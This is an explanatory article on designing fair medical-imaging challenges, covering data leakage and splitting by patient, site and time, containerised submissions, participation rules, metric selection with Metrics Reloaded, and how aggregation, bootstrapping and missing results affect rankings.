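Organisers have to divide their images into training, tuning and test sets. Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the training data in a way that could not happen in real use, and it usually makes the score too high.

The most common cause of leakage is splitting images at random when patients have several each. Suppose organisers put 20% of images in the test set, and each patient has 13 slices from a brain scan. A test slice avoids leakage only if the patient's other 12 slices also land in the test set, which has a chance of 0.2¹², or about four in a billion. Even if each patient has only two images, such as one of each eye, a test image's counterpart lands in the training set 80% of the time.

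The remedy is to *split by patient*, which means assigning each patient's images to the same set. Organisers should do this before cutting scans into slices or slides into tiles, and should split off the tuning set the same way. They also need to watch for patients who appear under two ID numbers, for example because they visited two hospitals.

*Splitting by site* keeps all images from one or more hospitals out of the training data. Images from one hospital share a scanner, its settings and, for tissue slides, the staining, and an algorithm can learn to recognise these. If a hospital treats mainly severe cases, recognising the hospital helps to predict the diagnosis. In ToothFairy2, all 480 training scans came from a centre in Modena, Italy, and all 50 test scans came from a hospital in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, which used a different scanner. The organisers also had five experts annotate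 the training scans and two others annotate the test scans, so that algorithms could not score better by learning particular annotators' habits.

The drawback is that nobody can tell why an entry did badly in Nijmegen, because the patients, the scanner and the annotators all changed at once. TriALS instead tested entries on cases from two hospitals that had supplied training data and one that had not. This allows a direct comparison, although the new hospital may have harder cases.

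*Splitting by time* trains on older scans and tests on newer ones, which is how a hospital would use the algorithm after buying it. A patient scanned in both periods must still be kept on one side of the split. Organisers must also check that each label was correct when the image was taken. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) describes a collection in which 6,074 patients had several chest X-rays, and all of a patient's X-rays carried the same diagnoses, even when they were years apart. A pneumonia from one hospital stay could therefore be the label for an X-ray taken long before it. The collection also gave each patient a fixed set of blood values and other measurements. Only 152 of the 9,821 distinct sets belonged to more than one patient, so an algorithm could use them to recognise patients. Splitting by patient removes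 any advantage from recognising them, but it doesn't correct the misdated diagnoses.

A strict test set would combine these splits, with new patients from a new hospital, scanned later than the training patients. When there are few hospitals, this leaves little to train on, so many organisers will have to settle for a split by patient plus one outside hospital.

### What leakage did to scores

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured the effect on a public set of 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained four standard networks to distinguish three tumour types, once with the data split by patient and once with it split by image, keeping the number of slices of each type the same. They scored the networks by balanced accuracy, which is the share of each tumour type identified correctly, averaged over the three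 types.

| Network | Split by patient | Split by image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.946 | 0.977 | 0.032 |
| ResNet50 | 0.939 | 0.982 | 0.043 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.925 | 0.967 | 0.042 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.925 | 0.971 | 0.046 |

The difference of 0.04 matters because ResNet50's error rate fell from about 6% to 2%. The top-scoring network also changed, from DenseNet121 to ResNet50. When Li and Oluwadare repeated the experiment with other random splits, the higher scores held up but the change in ranking did not. They could not establish that the networks recognised individual patients. In a further experiment, they kept the test slices fixed and added to the training data either other slices from the same patients or slices from other people. Only one of their five planned tests showed a clear effect.

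Other researchers have found much larger effects. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites a study by Yağış and colleagues in which splitting brain MRI by slice inflated networks' accuracy by 29% to 55% in detecting Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) reports that having tiles from one patient on both sides of the split raised scores on microscope images by up to 41 percentage points. The range is wide partly because leakage can raise scores more on hard problems. A network that already scores 0.94 on new patients can gain at most 0.06.

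Leakage can also appear after a challenge is over. The organisers of a 2019 competition on leukaemia released 10,661 pictures of single blood cells from 73 people, split so that each person's cells were in only one group. Some later papers seem to have ignored this split and reported near-perfect results. Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, found that splitting the pictures at random raised the AUROC by about 0.04. The AUROC is the chance that an algorithm gives a random diseased cell a higher score than a random healthy one. Albzour measured this increase with simple classifiers that cannot easily memorise a person's cells, so the effect on a fully trained network could be larger. The best network reached an AUROC of only 0.882 on 28 new people.

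Duplicate images are a separate problem, often created when someone merges public collections without noticing that one already contains part of another. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) checked popular sets of brain tumour images on Kaggle for duplicates. In the most widely used set, 460 of the 1,600 test images (29%) had a near-identical copy in the training set. In another, 22% of test images were exact copies of training images. About 82% of this second set was also in the first, so a team that trained on the first and used the second as an external test set would mostly be testing on its own training images.

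Vangala and colleagues then removed the 460 duplicates from the test set and scored nine networks again. The scores barely changed, rising by 0.009 on average. This does not show that the benchmark was sound, because 192 of the 201 test images they could trace to a patient still had another slice from that patient in the training set. The healthy and diseased images also came from different sources. A program that used only details such as file size and image dimensions, and not the image content, separated tumours from healthy brains with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, compared with 0.967 for the neural network ResNet-50.

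Organisers can run most of these checks in an afternoon:

1. Compute a digital fingerprint (a hash) of each image's pixels to find exact copies.
2. Shrink the images and compare every test image with every training image to find near-copies. Vangala and colleagues used 64 × 64 pixels and flagged pairs with a correlation of at least 0.98. Somebody should look at the flagged pairs, because scans of the same organ look alike. A common fingerprinting method for near-copies wrongly flagged 93% of the test images in a clean set of chest X-rays.
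3. Check that no patient number appears in more than one set.
4. Train a simple program on file details alone. If it does nearly as well as a neural network, the images need to be collected or prepared differently.

### Sending results or sending the algorithm

A sound split is of little use if teams can study the test images. In the older form of challenge, teams download the images, run their algorithms on their own computers and send back the results. Organisers hide the reference answers, but a team could still correct its outlines by hand or ask a radiologist for help. A short deadline, as in the 2007 liver challenge, limits such interventions but also puts slow programs at a disadvantage.

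Alternatively, teams send the algorithm in a container and the organisers run it.

| | Teams send results | Teams send a container |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the test images | Every team | The organisers and the platform |
| Correcting results by hand | Possible | Not possible |
| Who pays for computing | Each team | The organisers, the platform or a sponsor |
| Size of the algorithm | Whatever the team can afford | Limited by the platform's hardware |
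| Testing on new images later | Needs the team's help | Organisers can do it themselves |

Reinke and colleagues found that participants sent in only their results in more than 70% of tasks each year until 2021. By 2023, 75% of tasks required participants to submit the algorithm or its code.

The container must run without an internet connection, or it could send the test images to its makers. This also rules out algorithms that call a commercial AI model over the internet. In CHIMERA-agent, a 2026 challenge, teams must pack everything their program needs into the container beforehand. A program can also leak information about the images it reads by printing it in error messages. The ToothFairy2 organisers therefore ran trial submissions on five training scans, so teams could read the full output without learning anything about the test set. They had originally planned to use three of the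 test scans.

Keeping test images private has become more important as teams build on foundation models, large networks that others have trained on huge collections of data. In *Designing UNICORN*, Stegeman, Philipp and colleagues (2026) warn that public test images may end up in those collections, so a team might benefit from leakage without knowing it. Their benchmark, UNICORN, has 20 tasks with private test data from 17 institutions, which teams can access only through a container. ToothFairy2 has also kept its test set private since its competition ended, and it still accepts new entries. Later researchers can therefore compare their methods with the original ones, but they cannot inspect the test scans or look for errors in the reference.

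### Rules for taking part

A container hides the images, but each score a team receives still reveals something about the test set. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good versions of its algorithm, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best score will be 0.019 too high on average. With two versions, it would be 0.006 too high. Organisers therefore limit submissions. The safest rule is to allow one final entry and show no test scores before the deadline. ToothFairy2 allowed two final entries per team and counted only the latest.

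Organisers also need a rule on *outside training data*. A team with 10,000 private scans may beat a team with a better method, in which case the ranking mainly reflects who had more data. In the survey up to 2016, 85% of tasks had no published rule on this. ToothFairy2 and CHIMERA-agent both allow outside data and pretrained networks if they are public and the team declares them. In principle this gives every team the same opportunities, but organisers can hardly check what data a network was trained on. Banning all outside data allows a cleaner comparison of methods, but it excludes foundation models and so may not show what the best available algorithm can do.

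Maier-Hein and colleagues also warn that people who annotate the test set should not prepare extra training data for one team, because its algorithm could then learn the annotators' habits. They report that this has happened, whether or not anyone meant to cheat.

*Organisers' own entries* raise a similar concern, as colleagues of the organisers may have seen the test images or heard about the scoring early. Only 6% of tasks up to 2016 had a published policy on such entries. ToothFairy2 let members of the organisers' institutions compete, but marked their entries on the leaderboard and gave them no prizes. It also barred sponsors' employees from winning prizes, which mattered because the prize sponsor makes dental scanners. CHIMERA-agent goes further and leaves organisers' colleagues off the leaderboard.

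The hardest rule to enforce in ToothFairy2 was the one against duplicate accounts. In *ToothFairy2 Challenge Winners Announced!* (September 2024), Bolelli reported that the organisers had removed several entries that came from different accounts but used the same trained network, with only the final clean-up of the outlines changed. Bolelli and colleagues later explained that the entries had identical scores for many structures and scans, which would be implausible for networks trained separately. The organisers asked the account holders for an explanation, got no reply and deleted the duplicates.

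Removing them changed the order of the remaining teams. This can happen because ToothFairy2 ranked the teams separately on each structure and metric, then averaged the ranks. Suppose a smaller competition has four structures and three teams, A, B and C. On the first structure the order is A, C, B, and on the other three it is B, A, C. B's average rank is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.5, and A's is (1 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 1.75, so B wins. If C then enters two slightly altered copies from other accounts, and they rank next to the original each time, B drops to fifth on the first structure and its average becomes 2.0. A now wins with the same 1.75, although neither A nor B has changed its entry. The top three teams in ToothFairy2 had average ranks of 4.6, 4.8 and 5.2, so a few extra entries could easily have changed their order.

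Checking for identical scores catches only careless copying. A group that trains the same design twice from different random starting points gets two networks with different scores, and could enter both. To try to prevent this, CHIMERA-agent requires real names and verified profiles and allows each person to join only one team. Bolelli and colleagues plan stricter account checks, automatic searches for near-duplicates, and tests of how much the ranking changes when they leave out one entry.

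The case also shows that a well-sealed test set can still favour some entries. For most outlines, ToothFairy2's experts corrected drafts made by nnU-Net, a program that sets up a segmentation network automatically. The three best teams all used nnU-Net. Entries built on it win many other challenges too, so these may well have deserved to win. But if the experts left some of nnU-Net's typical mistakes uncorrected, entries built on it had an advantage that containers and submission limits could not remove.

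## Choosing metrics that fit the problem

Challenge organisers have many metrics to choose from. Maier-Hein and colleagues counted 97 different metrics in the tasks held up to 2016, about half of which appeared in only one task. For 77% of tasks, the organisers published no reason for their choice.

Researchers asked the organisers of 138 competitions held from 2018 to 2022 to justify their metrics. *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025) reports that about a quarter cited common practice and more than half gave no reason. Copying a popular metric is risky because one that suits one problem can give misleading results on another.

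### Classifying whole images

When an algorithm classifies patients as ill or healthy, its results fall into four groups. True positives (TP) are ill patients it flags, and false negatives (FN) are ill patients it misses. False positives (FP) are healthy patients it flags, and true negatives (TN) are healthy patients it does not flag.

In the earlier example, 10 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a liver tumour, and the algorithm has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It produces 9 true positives, 1 false negative, 99 false positives and 891 true negatives. The table compares it with a program that never flags anyone.

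| Metric | Formula | Algorithm | Useless program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all patients | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 | 0 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.90 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.08 | Undefined |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | 0.999 | 0.99 |
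| F1 score | 2 TP / (2 TP + FP + FN) | 0.15 | 0 |

The useless program wins on accuracy because 99% of the patients are healthy. Balanced accuracy puts the two in the right order, but a score of 0.90 gives no hint of how many alarms are false. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) does reflect this, since it is high only if sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV are all high:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

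The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and the algorithm gets 0.26. In a test set where half the patients are ill, the same algorithm would get 0.80, whereas its balanced accuracy would be 0.90 in both test sets. MCC is therefore a poor choice for comparing results between datasets with different shares of ill patients.

How much a false alarm matters depends on the follow-up test. A quick ultrasound is a small burden to accept for finding a tumour, but an unnecessary biopsy is a larger one. *Expected cost* weights each kind of error by how bad it is and averages over all patients. If a missed tumour counts 50 times as much as a false alarm, the algorithm's expected cost is (50 + 99) / 1,000 = 0.149, and that of the useless program is 0.5. At a ratio of 5, the useless program has the lower expected cost (0.05 against 0.104). The algorithm is worth using only if a missed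 tumour is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

All these metrics assume a fixed cutoff. Most algorithms give each patient a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the score above which a patient is flagged. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients flagged, for every possible cutoff. The area under it, the AUROC, is the chance that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one. Suppose two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ill patient scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. When a disease is rare, most flagged patients can be healthy even if the AUROC is high. *Average precision* (AP) reflects these false alarms because it summarises the PPV at different levels of sensitivity.

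The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the algorithm squared every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but a patient's risk of 0.5 would become 0.25. Doctors who act on the score itself also need good *calibration*, which means, for example, that about 80% of patients with a score of 0.8 are ill. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group patients by score, take the gap between the average score and the share who are ill in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is simpler: the average squared difference between each patient's score and the outcome (1 if ill, 0 if healthy).

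The ECE and the Brier score can rank algorithms in opposite orders. Suppose half the patients are ill, and one algorithm gives everybody a score of 0.5. Its ECE is a perfect 0, although it does not distinguish ill patients from healthy ones, and its Brier score is 0.25. Another algorithm gives every ill patient 0.9 and every healthy patient 0.1. Its ECE is worse, at 0.1, but its Brier score is much better, at 0.01. The ECE also tends to be above zero in small test sets, even for a perfectly calibrated algorithm.

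### Outlining structures

The Dice score and the Jaccard index, also known as intersection over union (IoU), measure overlap. Distance metrics measure how far apart two outlines are, in pixels or millimetres.

The *Hausdorff distance* (HD) is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. *HD95* instead takes the 95th percentile of these distances in each direction and keeps the larger of the two. The *normalised surface distance* (NSD) is the share of both outlines that lies within a tolerance that the organisers choose, such as 2 mm, of the other outline. Despite the name, a higher NSD is better, and 1 is the maximum.

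The size of a structure strongly affects the Dice score. Suppose an algorithm draws a lesion of 3 × 3 pixels with the correct shape but one pixel too far to the right. Six of the nine pixels overlap, so the Dice score is 2 × 6 / 18 = 0.67. The same mistake on an organ of 100 × 100 pixels leaves 9,900 of 10,000 pixels overlapping, for a score of 0.99.

| Mistake | Dice, 3 × 3 lesion | Dice, 100 × 100 organ | HD for both |
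|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by one pixel | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1 pixel |
| One pixel too large on every side | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.4 pixels |
| One pixel too small on every side | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1.4 pixels |

For the small lesion, drawing the outline too small lowers the Dice score far more than drawing it too large by the same margin. An algorithm can therefore raise its average score by drawing small outlines slightly larger when its prediction is uncertain. If radiologists' outlines differ by a pixel, a score of 0.67 on such a lesion may be as good as anyone can expect.

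HD avoids the size effect but is very sensitive to stray pixels. If the algorithm marks a stray pixel 50 pixels from the organ, HD jumps from 1 to 50. HD95 stays at 1 because the stray pixel is only one of about 400 on the outline. But on the 3 × 3 lesion, a stray pixel is one of nine, which is more than 5%, so HD95 rises sharply too.

This sensitivity can change which algorithm wins. Maier-Hein and colleagues found that organisers used HD or HD95 in 47% of segmentation tasks, usually HD. When they ranked the 2015 entries by both metrics, one algorithm came last of ten by HD but first by HD95. An algorithm that produced accurate outlines and a few distant specks would get rankings like these. Whether it should win depends on the use. A surgeon can disregard a speck, but a radiotherapy system that treated the speck as tumour might irradiate healthy tissue.

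NSD also gives little weight to a single speck, and its tolerance lets organisers ignore boundary differences no larger than those between experts. They should base the tolerance on measured disagreement between experts, since one that is too large can make every entry look perfect.

### Finding and counting objects

In detection, organisers first need a rule for when a mark counts as finding an object. They may require the mark's centre to lie inside the reference outline, or the IoU to exceed a threshold, often 0.5. The shifted 3 × 3 lesion has an IoU of 6 / 12 = 0.5, which does not exceed that threshold, so a one-pixel error would count as both a miss and a false alarm. The same shift would give the organ an IoU of 0.98.

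Organisers also need a rule for two marks on the same object. A common one is to match the object to the mark with the higher confidence score and count the other mark as a false positive.

Detection tasks have no countable true negatives, because an image contains no fixed number of places where an algorithm could correctly mark nothing. This rules out accuracy, specificity and the AUROC. Sensitivity, PPV and the F1 score still work if organisers count objects instead of patients. Organisers can measure performance across all cutoffs with AP or the free-response ROC (FROC) score, which summarises sensitivity at different numbers of false positives per image.

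Different metrics can share a name. "Mean average precision" normally means AP averaged over several classes of object, but in 2018 the organisers of a well-known competition on cell images used the term for a metric in which "precision" was TP / (TP + FP + FN). Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, found that several influential later papers repeated the mistake, so two results with this label may not be comparable.

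### Working through Metrics Reloaded

In *Metrics Reloaded*, Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) turned such considerations into a step-by-step procedure. They argue that the choice of metrics should depend on the properties of the problem, not on the type of image or the design of the algorithm. A liver on CT and an embryo under a microscope call for almost the same metrics, because each is a single object that is large compared with the pixels.

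Suppose a hospital wants a program that marks multiple sclerosis lesions (small patches of damage in the brain) on MRI scans. Neurologists look for new lesions to judge whether a treatment is working.

The hospital starts by *assigning the problem category* as image classification, object detection, semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel) or instance segmentation (outlining each object separately). The right category is object detection, because the neurologists need to know about every lesion. Maier-Hein and colleagues also place this problem there in their own examples. Many researchers would instead choose semantic segmentation and compute one Dice score per brain, which can rank the wrong program first. Suppose a patient has one lesion of 1,000 voxels and four of 10 voxels each. Program A outlines the large lesion perfectly but misses the others, and scores 0.98. Program B, which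 the neurologists would prefer, finds all five but marks only 80% of each, and scores 0.89.

Next, the hospital fills in the *problem fingerprint*, a list of properties that affect the choice of metric. These are some of its answers:

| Question | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| How exactly must the program locate a lesion? | Roughly | A loose matching rule is enough |
| Are the lesions small? | Many are | Use a low overlap threshold |
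| Do their sizes vary a lot? | Yes | Report small and large lesions separately |
| Is one kind of error worse? | Yes, missing a lesion | Give sensitivity more weight than PPV |
| Does each mark have a confidence score? | Yes | Add a metric that covers all cutoffs |
| Can a scan have no lesions? | Yes | Decide how to treat undefined scores |
| Do patients have several scans? | Yes | Average within each patient first |

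The hospital then follows the *decision path* for object detection. It has to choose a matching rule, a way to handle double matches, and the metrics. It might accept any IoU above 0.1 and count a second mark on the same lesion as a false positive. For a fixed cutoff, Maier-Hein and colleagues suggest the Fβ score, a version of F1 with adjustable weights:

Fβ = (1 + β²) TP / ((1 + β²) TP + β² FN + FP)

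A β above 1 puts more weight on missed lesions than on false alarms. Suppose ten scans contain 40 lesions. With a high cutoff, the program finds 32 and raises 8 false alarms. With a low one, it finds 36 and raises 24. F1 is higher for the high cutoff (0.80 against 0.72), but F2 is slightly higher for the low one (0.82 against 0.80). The hospital should fix β before it sees any results, or it could choose the value that suits a program it already prefers.

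The last step in the selection is to add *complementary metrics*. AP and the FROC score both cover all cutoffs, and Maier-Hein and colleagues describe AP as more standardised and FROC as easier to interpret. The hospital picks FROC, because neurologists can judge how many false alarms per scan they would accept. If they also want to track lesion volume, they need separate metrics, such as the error in total volume. Reporting IoU alongside Dice would add no information, since each can be calculated from the other.

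The hospital still has to apply the metrics correctly. Sensitivity is undefined on a scan without lesions, so the hospital can report the number of false alarms instead. If a segmentation algorithm misses a structure, there is no outline to measure, and Maier-Hein and colleagues advise assigning the worst possible value, such as the length of the image's diagonal for the Hausdorff distance. They also provide tested code, because different programs can compute different scores from the same outlines.

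### How the experts reached agreement

The recommendations came from a Delphi process, in which a panel answers repeated questionnaires and sees feedback between rounds. The panel began in December 2020 with 30 experts and grew to 73, from 65 institutions in 18 countries. A core team held five workshops and wrote nine surveys, which the other members answered. Smaller groups drafted the recommendations for each problem category.

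In the summer of 2022 the team published a draft and asked for comments on social media and mailing lists, and 186 researchers responded. Their comments led the team to add advice on calibration and a metric called expected cost, which was better known in speech recognition.

The panel finally voted on ten parts of the framework, each needing more than 75% agreement. Nine passed in the first round, with at most 7% against. The part on calibration took two revisions. Some members wanted to rely only on metrics like the Brier score, for much the same reason as in the example above, where a useless program got the better ECE.

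### The catalogue of pitfalls

A panel of 62 experts compiled the companion paper in a similar way. Reinke and colleagues list 37 sources of error, which they group by whether the researcher chose the wrong problem category, selected metrics poorly or applied them poorly. They could not find about 30% of these errors in research papers or elsewhere online, so even careful researchers would have had trouble looking them up.

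| Class of pitfall | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong problem category | Researchers score a predicted protein image by its correlation with the real one and get a high value, although the program has outlined the protein badly |
| Selection: users' needs | Accuracy is the same whether an algorithm mistakes a severe disease for a moderate or a mild one |
| Selection: structures | A box around a structure in several pieces contains much background, so a mark can match the box without touching the structure |
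| Selection: dataset | One wrongly annotated pixel greatly increases HD |
| Selection: algorithm's output | The algorithm marks nothing, and the formula divides by zero |
| Application: implementation | Two widely used programs treat equal confidence scores differently and compute different values of AP |
| Application: averaging | One patient supplies most of the images and dominates the average |
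| Application: ranking | Organisers count one metric twice under two names, as happened in three of the 138 competitions |
| Application: reporting | A box plot hides a cluster of images on which the algorithm failed |
| Application: interpretation | A difference too small to matter to doctors decides who ranks higher |

### Objections to the framework

Metrics Reloaded is hard to use on paper because its main flowchart leads into nine others. In their 2025 editorial, Reinke and colleagues concede that the original publications are "very long and harder to read". They point to an online tool that shows users only the questions they need and has shortcuts for 21 common uses. The tool removes most of the difficulty, but anyone who takes a shortcut skips questions that might have revealed an unusual problem.

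A more basic worry is that the experts who voted could share a mistake. Only 7% of the panel had a purely clinical background, while 66% had a technical one. Maier-Hein and colleagues reply that there is no way to prove one set of metrics better than another, and that medical researchers developed respected reporting guidelines the same way. They also tried the framework on a range of biological and medical problems.

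Much of the advice does not depend on the vote. Simple arithmetic shows that the Dice score penalises small lesions and that accuracy can favour a program that never flags anyone. The vote matters more for choices between defensible options, such as preferring expected cost to the older weighted kappa for graded diseases. Organisers can reasonably choose differently in those cases if they have a good reason and explain it. Better evidence would come from testing whether algorithms chosen with the recommended metrics help doctors more than those chosen by Dice alone.

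The framework also covers only problems whose answers are categories, which excludes registration and predictions of a continuous quantity, such as a patient's age. It excludes fuzzy references too, so it offers little help to organisers who want to preserve disagreement between annotators.

### Reconstruction, synthesis and surgery

In reconstruction, an algorithm turns a scanner's raw measurements into an image. In synthesis, it creates a new image, for example a CT scan computed from an MRI scan. Researchers usually compare the result with a reference image by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) or the structural similarity index (SSIM). With M as the highest possible brightness and MSE as the mean squared difference between the two images,

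PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(M² / MSE)

SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. According to *M3-Score* (2026), SSIM and PSNR both underestimate blurring, and PSNR also depends heavily on how researchers scale the brightness values.

Averages over a whole image can also hide a missing lesion. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) treats this problem mathematically. Suppose an algorithm erases a 1 ml lesion from an image of a 1.4-litre brain, and the squared error in the lesion is 100 times as large as elsewhere. The MSE rises by only 7% and PSNR falls by 0.3 decibels, which few readers of a results table would notice.

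Other metrics for synthesis use a pretrained neural network to summarise real and artificial images before comparing them. *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (2026) found that no metric detected every deliberate failure across 233 settings. Using a different network changed whether a metric detected a failure, or how severe the failure had to be before it did, in 38% of comparisons on CT and 61% on chest X-rays. Such a score therefore means little unless the paper names the network.

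A 2025 poster by MICCAI's Special Interest Group for Biomedical Image Analysis Challenges lists two versions of Metrics Reloaded as work in progress, one for reconstruction and synthesis and one for surgery. No finished framework for reconstruction or synthesis seems to have appeared by late 2026.

Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, collected pitfalls and advice from 92 experts. Their main concern is that researchers score a video as if its frames were separate pictures. Suppose a program names the current phase of an operation and is wrong on every tenth frame. Its accuracy is 90%, but the display keeps flickering. A program that recognises a new phase 12 frames late in a 100-frame clip scores only 88%, though most surgeons would find it easier to use.

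Averaging over frames also hides poor performance on difficult ones. In a competition on outlining surgical instruments, the algorithms' median Dice score was typically 0.34 lower on frames where instruments crossed than across all frames.

Reinke and colleagues also examined 46 papers on surgical AI from the 2023 MICCAI conference. Only 30% properly justified their metrics, and only one paper used a metric for consistency over time. A simpler check of 89 papers from the 2025 conference found no general improvement, although the first version of Metrics Reloaded had been public for three years by then.

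## Turning scores into a ranking

After scoring every algorithm on every test case, organisers have to turn the scores into a ranking. Researchers tend to treat the winner as the state of the art and compare their own methods with it. Maier-Hein and colleagues found a final ranking for 39% of the tasks held up to 2016.

Suppose two algorithms outline the liver on five scans and the organisers compute these Dice scores:

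| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Algorithm B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A is slightly better on four scans and fails on the fifth. The winner depends on what the organisers do with these ten numbers:

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all cases | 0.80 | 0.88 | B |
| Median of all cases | 0.90 | 0.88 | A |
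| Rank on each case, then average the ranks (lower is better) | 1.2 | 1.8 | A |
| Mean without case 5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | A |
| A submits nothing for case 5 and the organisers ignore the gap | 0.90 | 0.88 | A |
| A submits nothing for case 5 and the organisers count it as 0 | 0.72 | 0.88 | B |

A radiologist who checks every outline might prefer A, because an outline that scores 0.40 is easy to spot and redraw. A hospital that runs the program unattended would be safer with B.

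### The order of averaging and ranking

In aggregate-then-rank, organisers average each algorithm's scores over all cases and then order the averages. In rank-then-aggregate, they order the algorithms on each case and then average the ranks. Rank-then-aggregate discards the size of the gaps between scores. If A had scored 0.87 on case 5 instead of 0.40, its average rank would still be 1.2. The median also hides failures, since A's median would stay at 0.90 even if two of its five scores were zero.

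The same pattern occurred in the 2024 Intrapartum Ultrasound Grand Challenge (IUGC), which asked teams to measure from ultrasound videos how far a baby's head has descended during labour. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks of IUGC*, ranked the teams by five rules. One of the measurements is the distance between the baby's head and the mother's pubic bone. The team BioMedIA came fourth on this measurement by mean error, but first when the organisers ranked the teams on each video and then averaged the ranks. Its program was probably very accurate on most videos and far off on a few, like algorithm A.

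To see how common such changes are, Maier-Hein and colleagues recomputed the rankings of 56 segmentation tasks from 2015. They started with the mean Hausdorff distance, then replaced the mean with the median, or ranked on each case first. They compared the resulting orders using Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of algorithms:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

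Two rankings can have a high tau but different winners. Four algorithms form six pairs. If two rankings differ only in the order of the top two, five pairs agree and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. With ten algorithms there are 45 pairs, and the same swap gives a tau of 0.96. If all ten algorithms swap places with a neighbour, tau is still 0.78.

In one task, the rankings by mean and by median had a Kendall's tau of 0.74, so about 13% of the pairs were reversed. In another, the rankings from averaging first and from ranking first had a tau of 0.85. Maier-Hein and colleagues picked out both tasks because important places changed despite the fairly high values. In some tasks, almost every team moved. The choice between mean and median may matter less for the Dice score than for the Hausdorff distance, which has no upper limit, so a single very bad case can shift the mean a long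 way without affecting the median.

### How easily the winner changes

Organisers have only one test set, but they can estimate how much the ranking depends on it with a bootstrap:

1. Draw as many cases as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
2. Rank the algorithms on this new set by the usual rule.
3. Repeat both steps, typically 1,000 times.
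4. Count how often the original winner comes first.

In the example, case 5 is missing from 33% of the bootstrap samples (0.8⁵), and A ranks first by the mean in those. B keeps its first place in the other 67%, where case 5 appears at least once.

When Maier-Hein and colleagues did this for the 56 tasks, ranking by mean score, the winner stayed first in every sample in only 21% of tasks with the Dice score, 11% with the Hausdorff distance and 9% with HD95. A winner that lost first place in even one sample failed this test, so the figures do not mean that 79% of the Dice rankings had the wrong winner. With the Dice score, a median of 15% of the losing teams came first in at least 1% of the samples, and in some tasks all of them did.

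They also left out one test case at a time, and another team then took first place up to 16% of the time. In one task, 67% of the losing teams could come first this way, though that would be only two of three losers if the task had four teams. A single case had this much influence because the test sets were small. In a typical set of 20 cases, each one contributes 5% of the mean.

A winner can be stable even on a small test set if its lead is large. TriALS had at most 28 test cases per hospital, yet Elbatel and colleagues report that, on the scans with dye, the winner came first in all 1,000 bootstrap samples at each hospital. Its mean Dice score was 0.085 to 0.164 higher than the next-best team's.

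A bootstrap percentage measures how often the winner keeps its lead when the test patients are resampled, not the probability that it is really the best. If two algorithms are equally good, one will still lead on any particular test set, and on average it will keep that lead in about 75% of the bootstrap samples. A bootstrap also draws only from patients the organisers already have, so it cannot show whether the ranking would hold at another hospital. In IUGC, team rankings on the measurements agreed only moderately between the three hospitals, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.63 (1 would be perfect agreement), while the correlations for outlining were above 0.93.

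### Missing results

If organisers average only the results they receive, an algorithm can gain first place by submitting nothing for a case on which it would score poorly. Maier-Hein and colleagues found no published rule on missing results for 82% of tasks.

Maier-Hein and colleagues then tested how much teams could gain from this. They took each of the 419 entries that had not won, deleted every result with a Dice score below 0.5, and averaged the rest. A quarter of these entries would have moved into first place, and in 9% of the tasks every team could have won this way. They chose the threshold, according to the early version of the study, because they assumed a team could recognise such poor outlines by eye, without seeing the reference. The 25% figure is probably too high in practice, because they used the reference to find the failures and a team without it would miss some.

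Running the algorithms in containers stops anyone from looking at the outlines before submitting them, but it does not remove the problem, because a program can still return an empty result whenever its confidence is low.

The usual remedy is to give a missing result the worst possible score. For the Dice score this is 0, which lowers A's mean to 0.72. In rank-then-aggregate, an algorithm with no result for a case comes last on that case. A was already last on case 5, so it gains nothing by leaving that result out.

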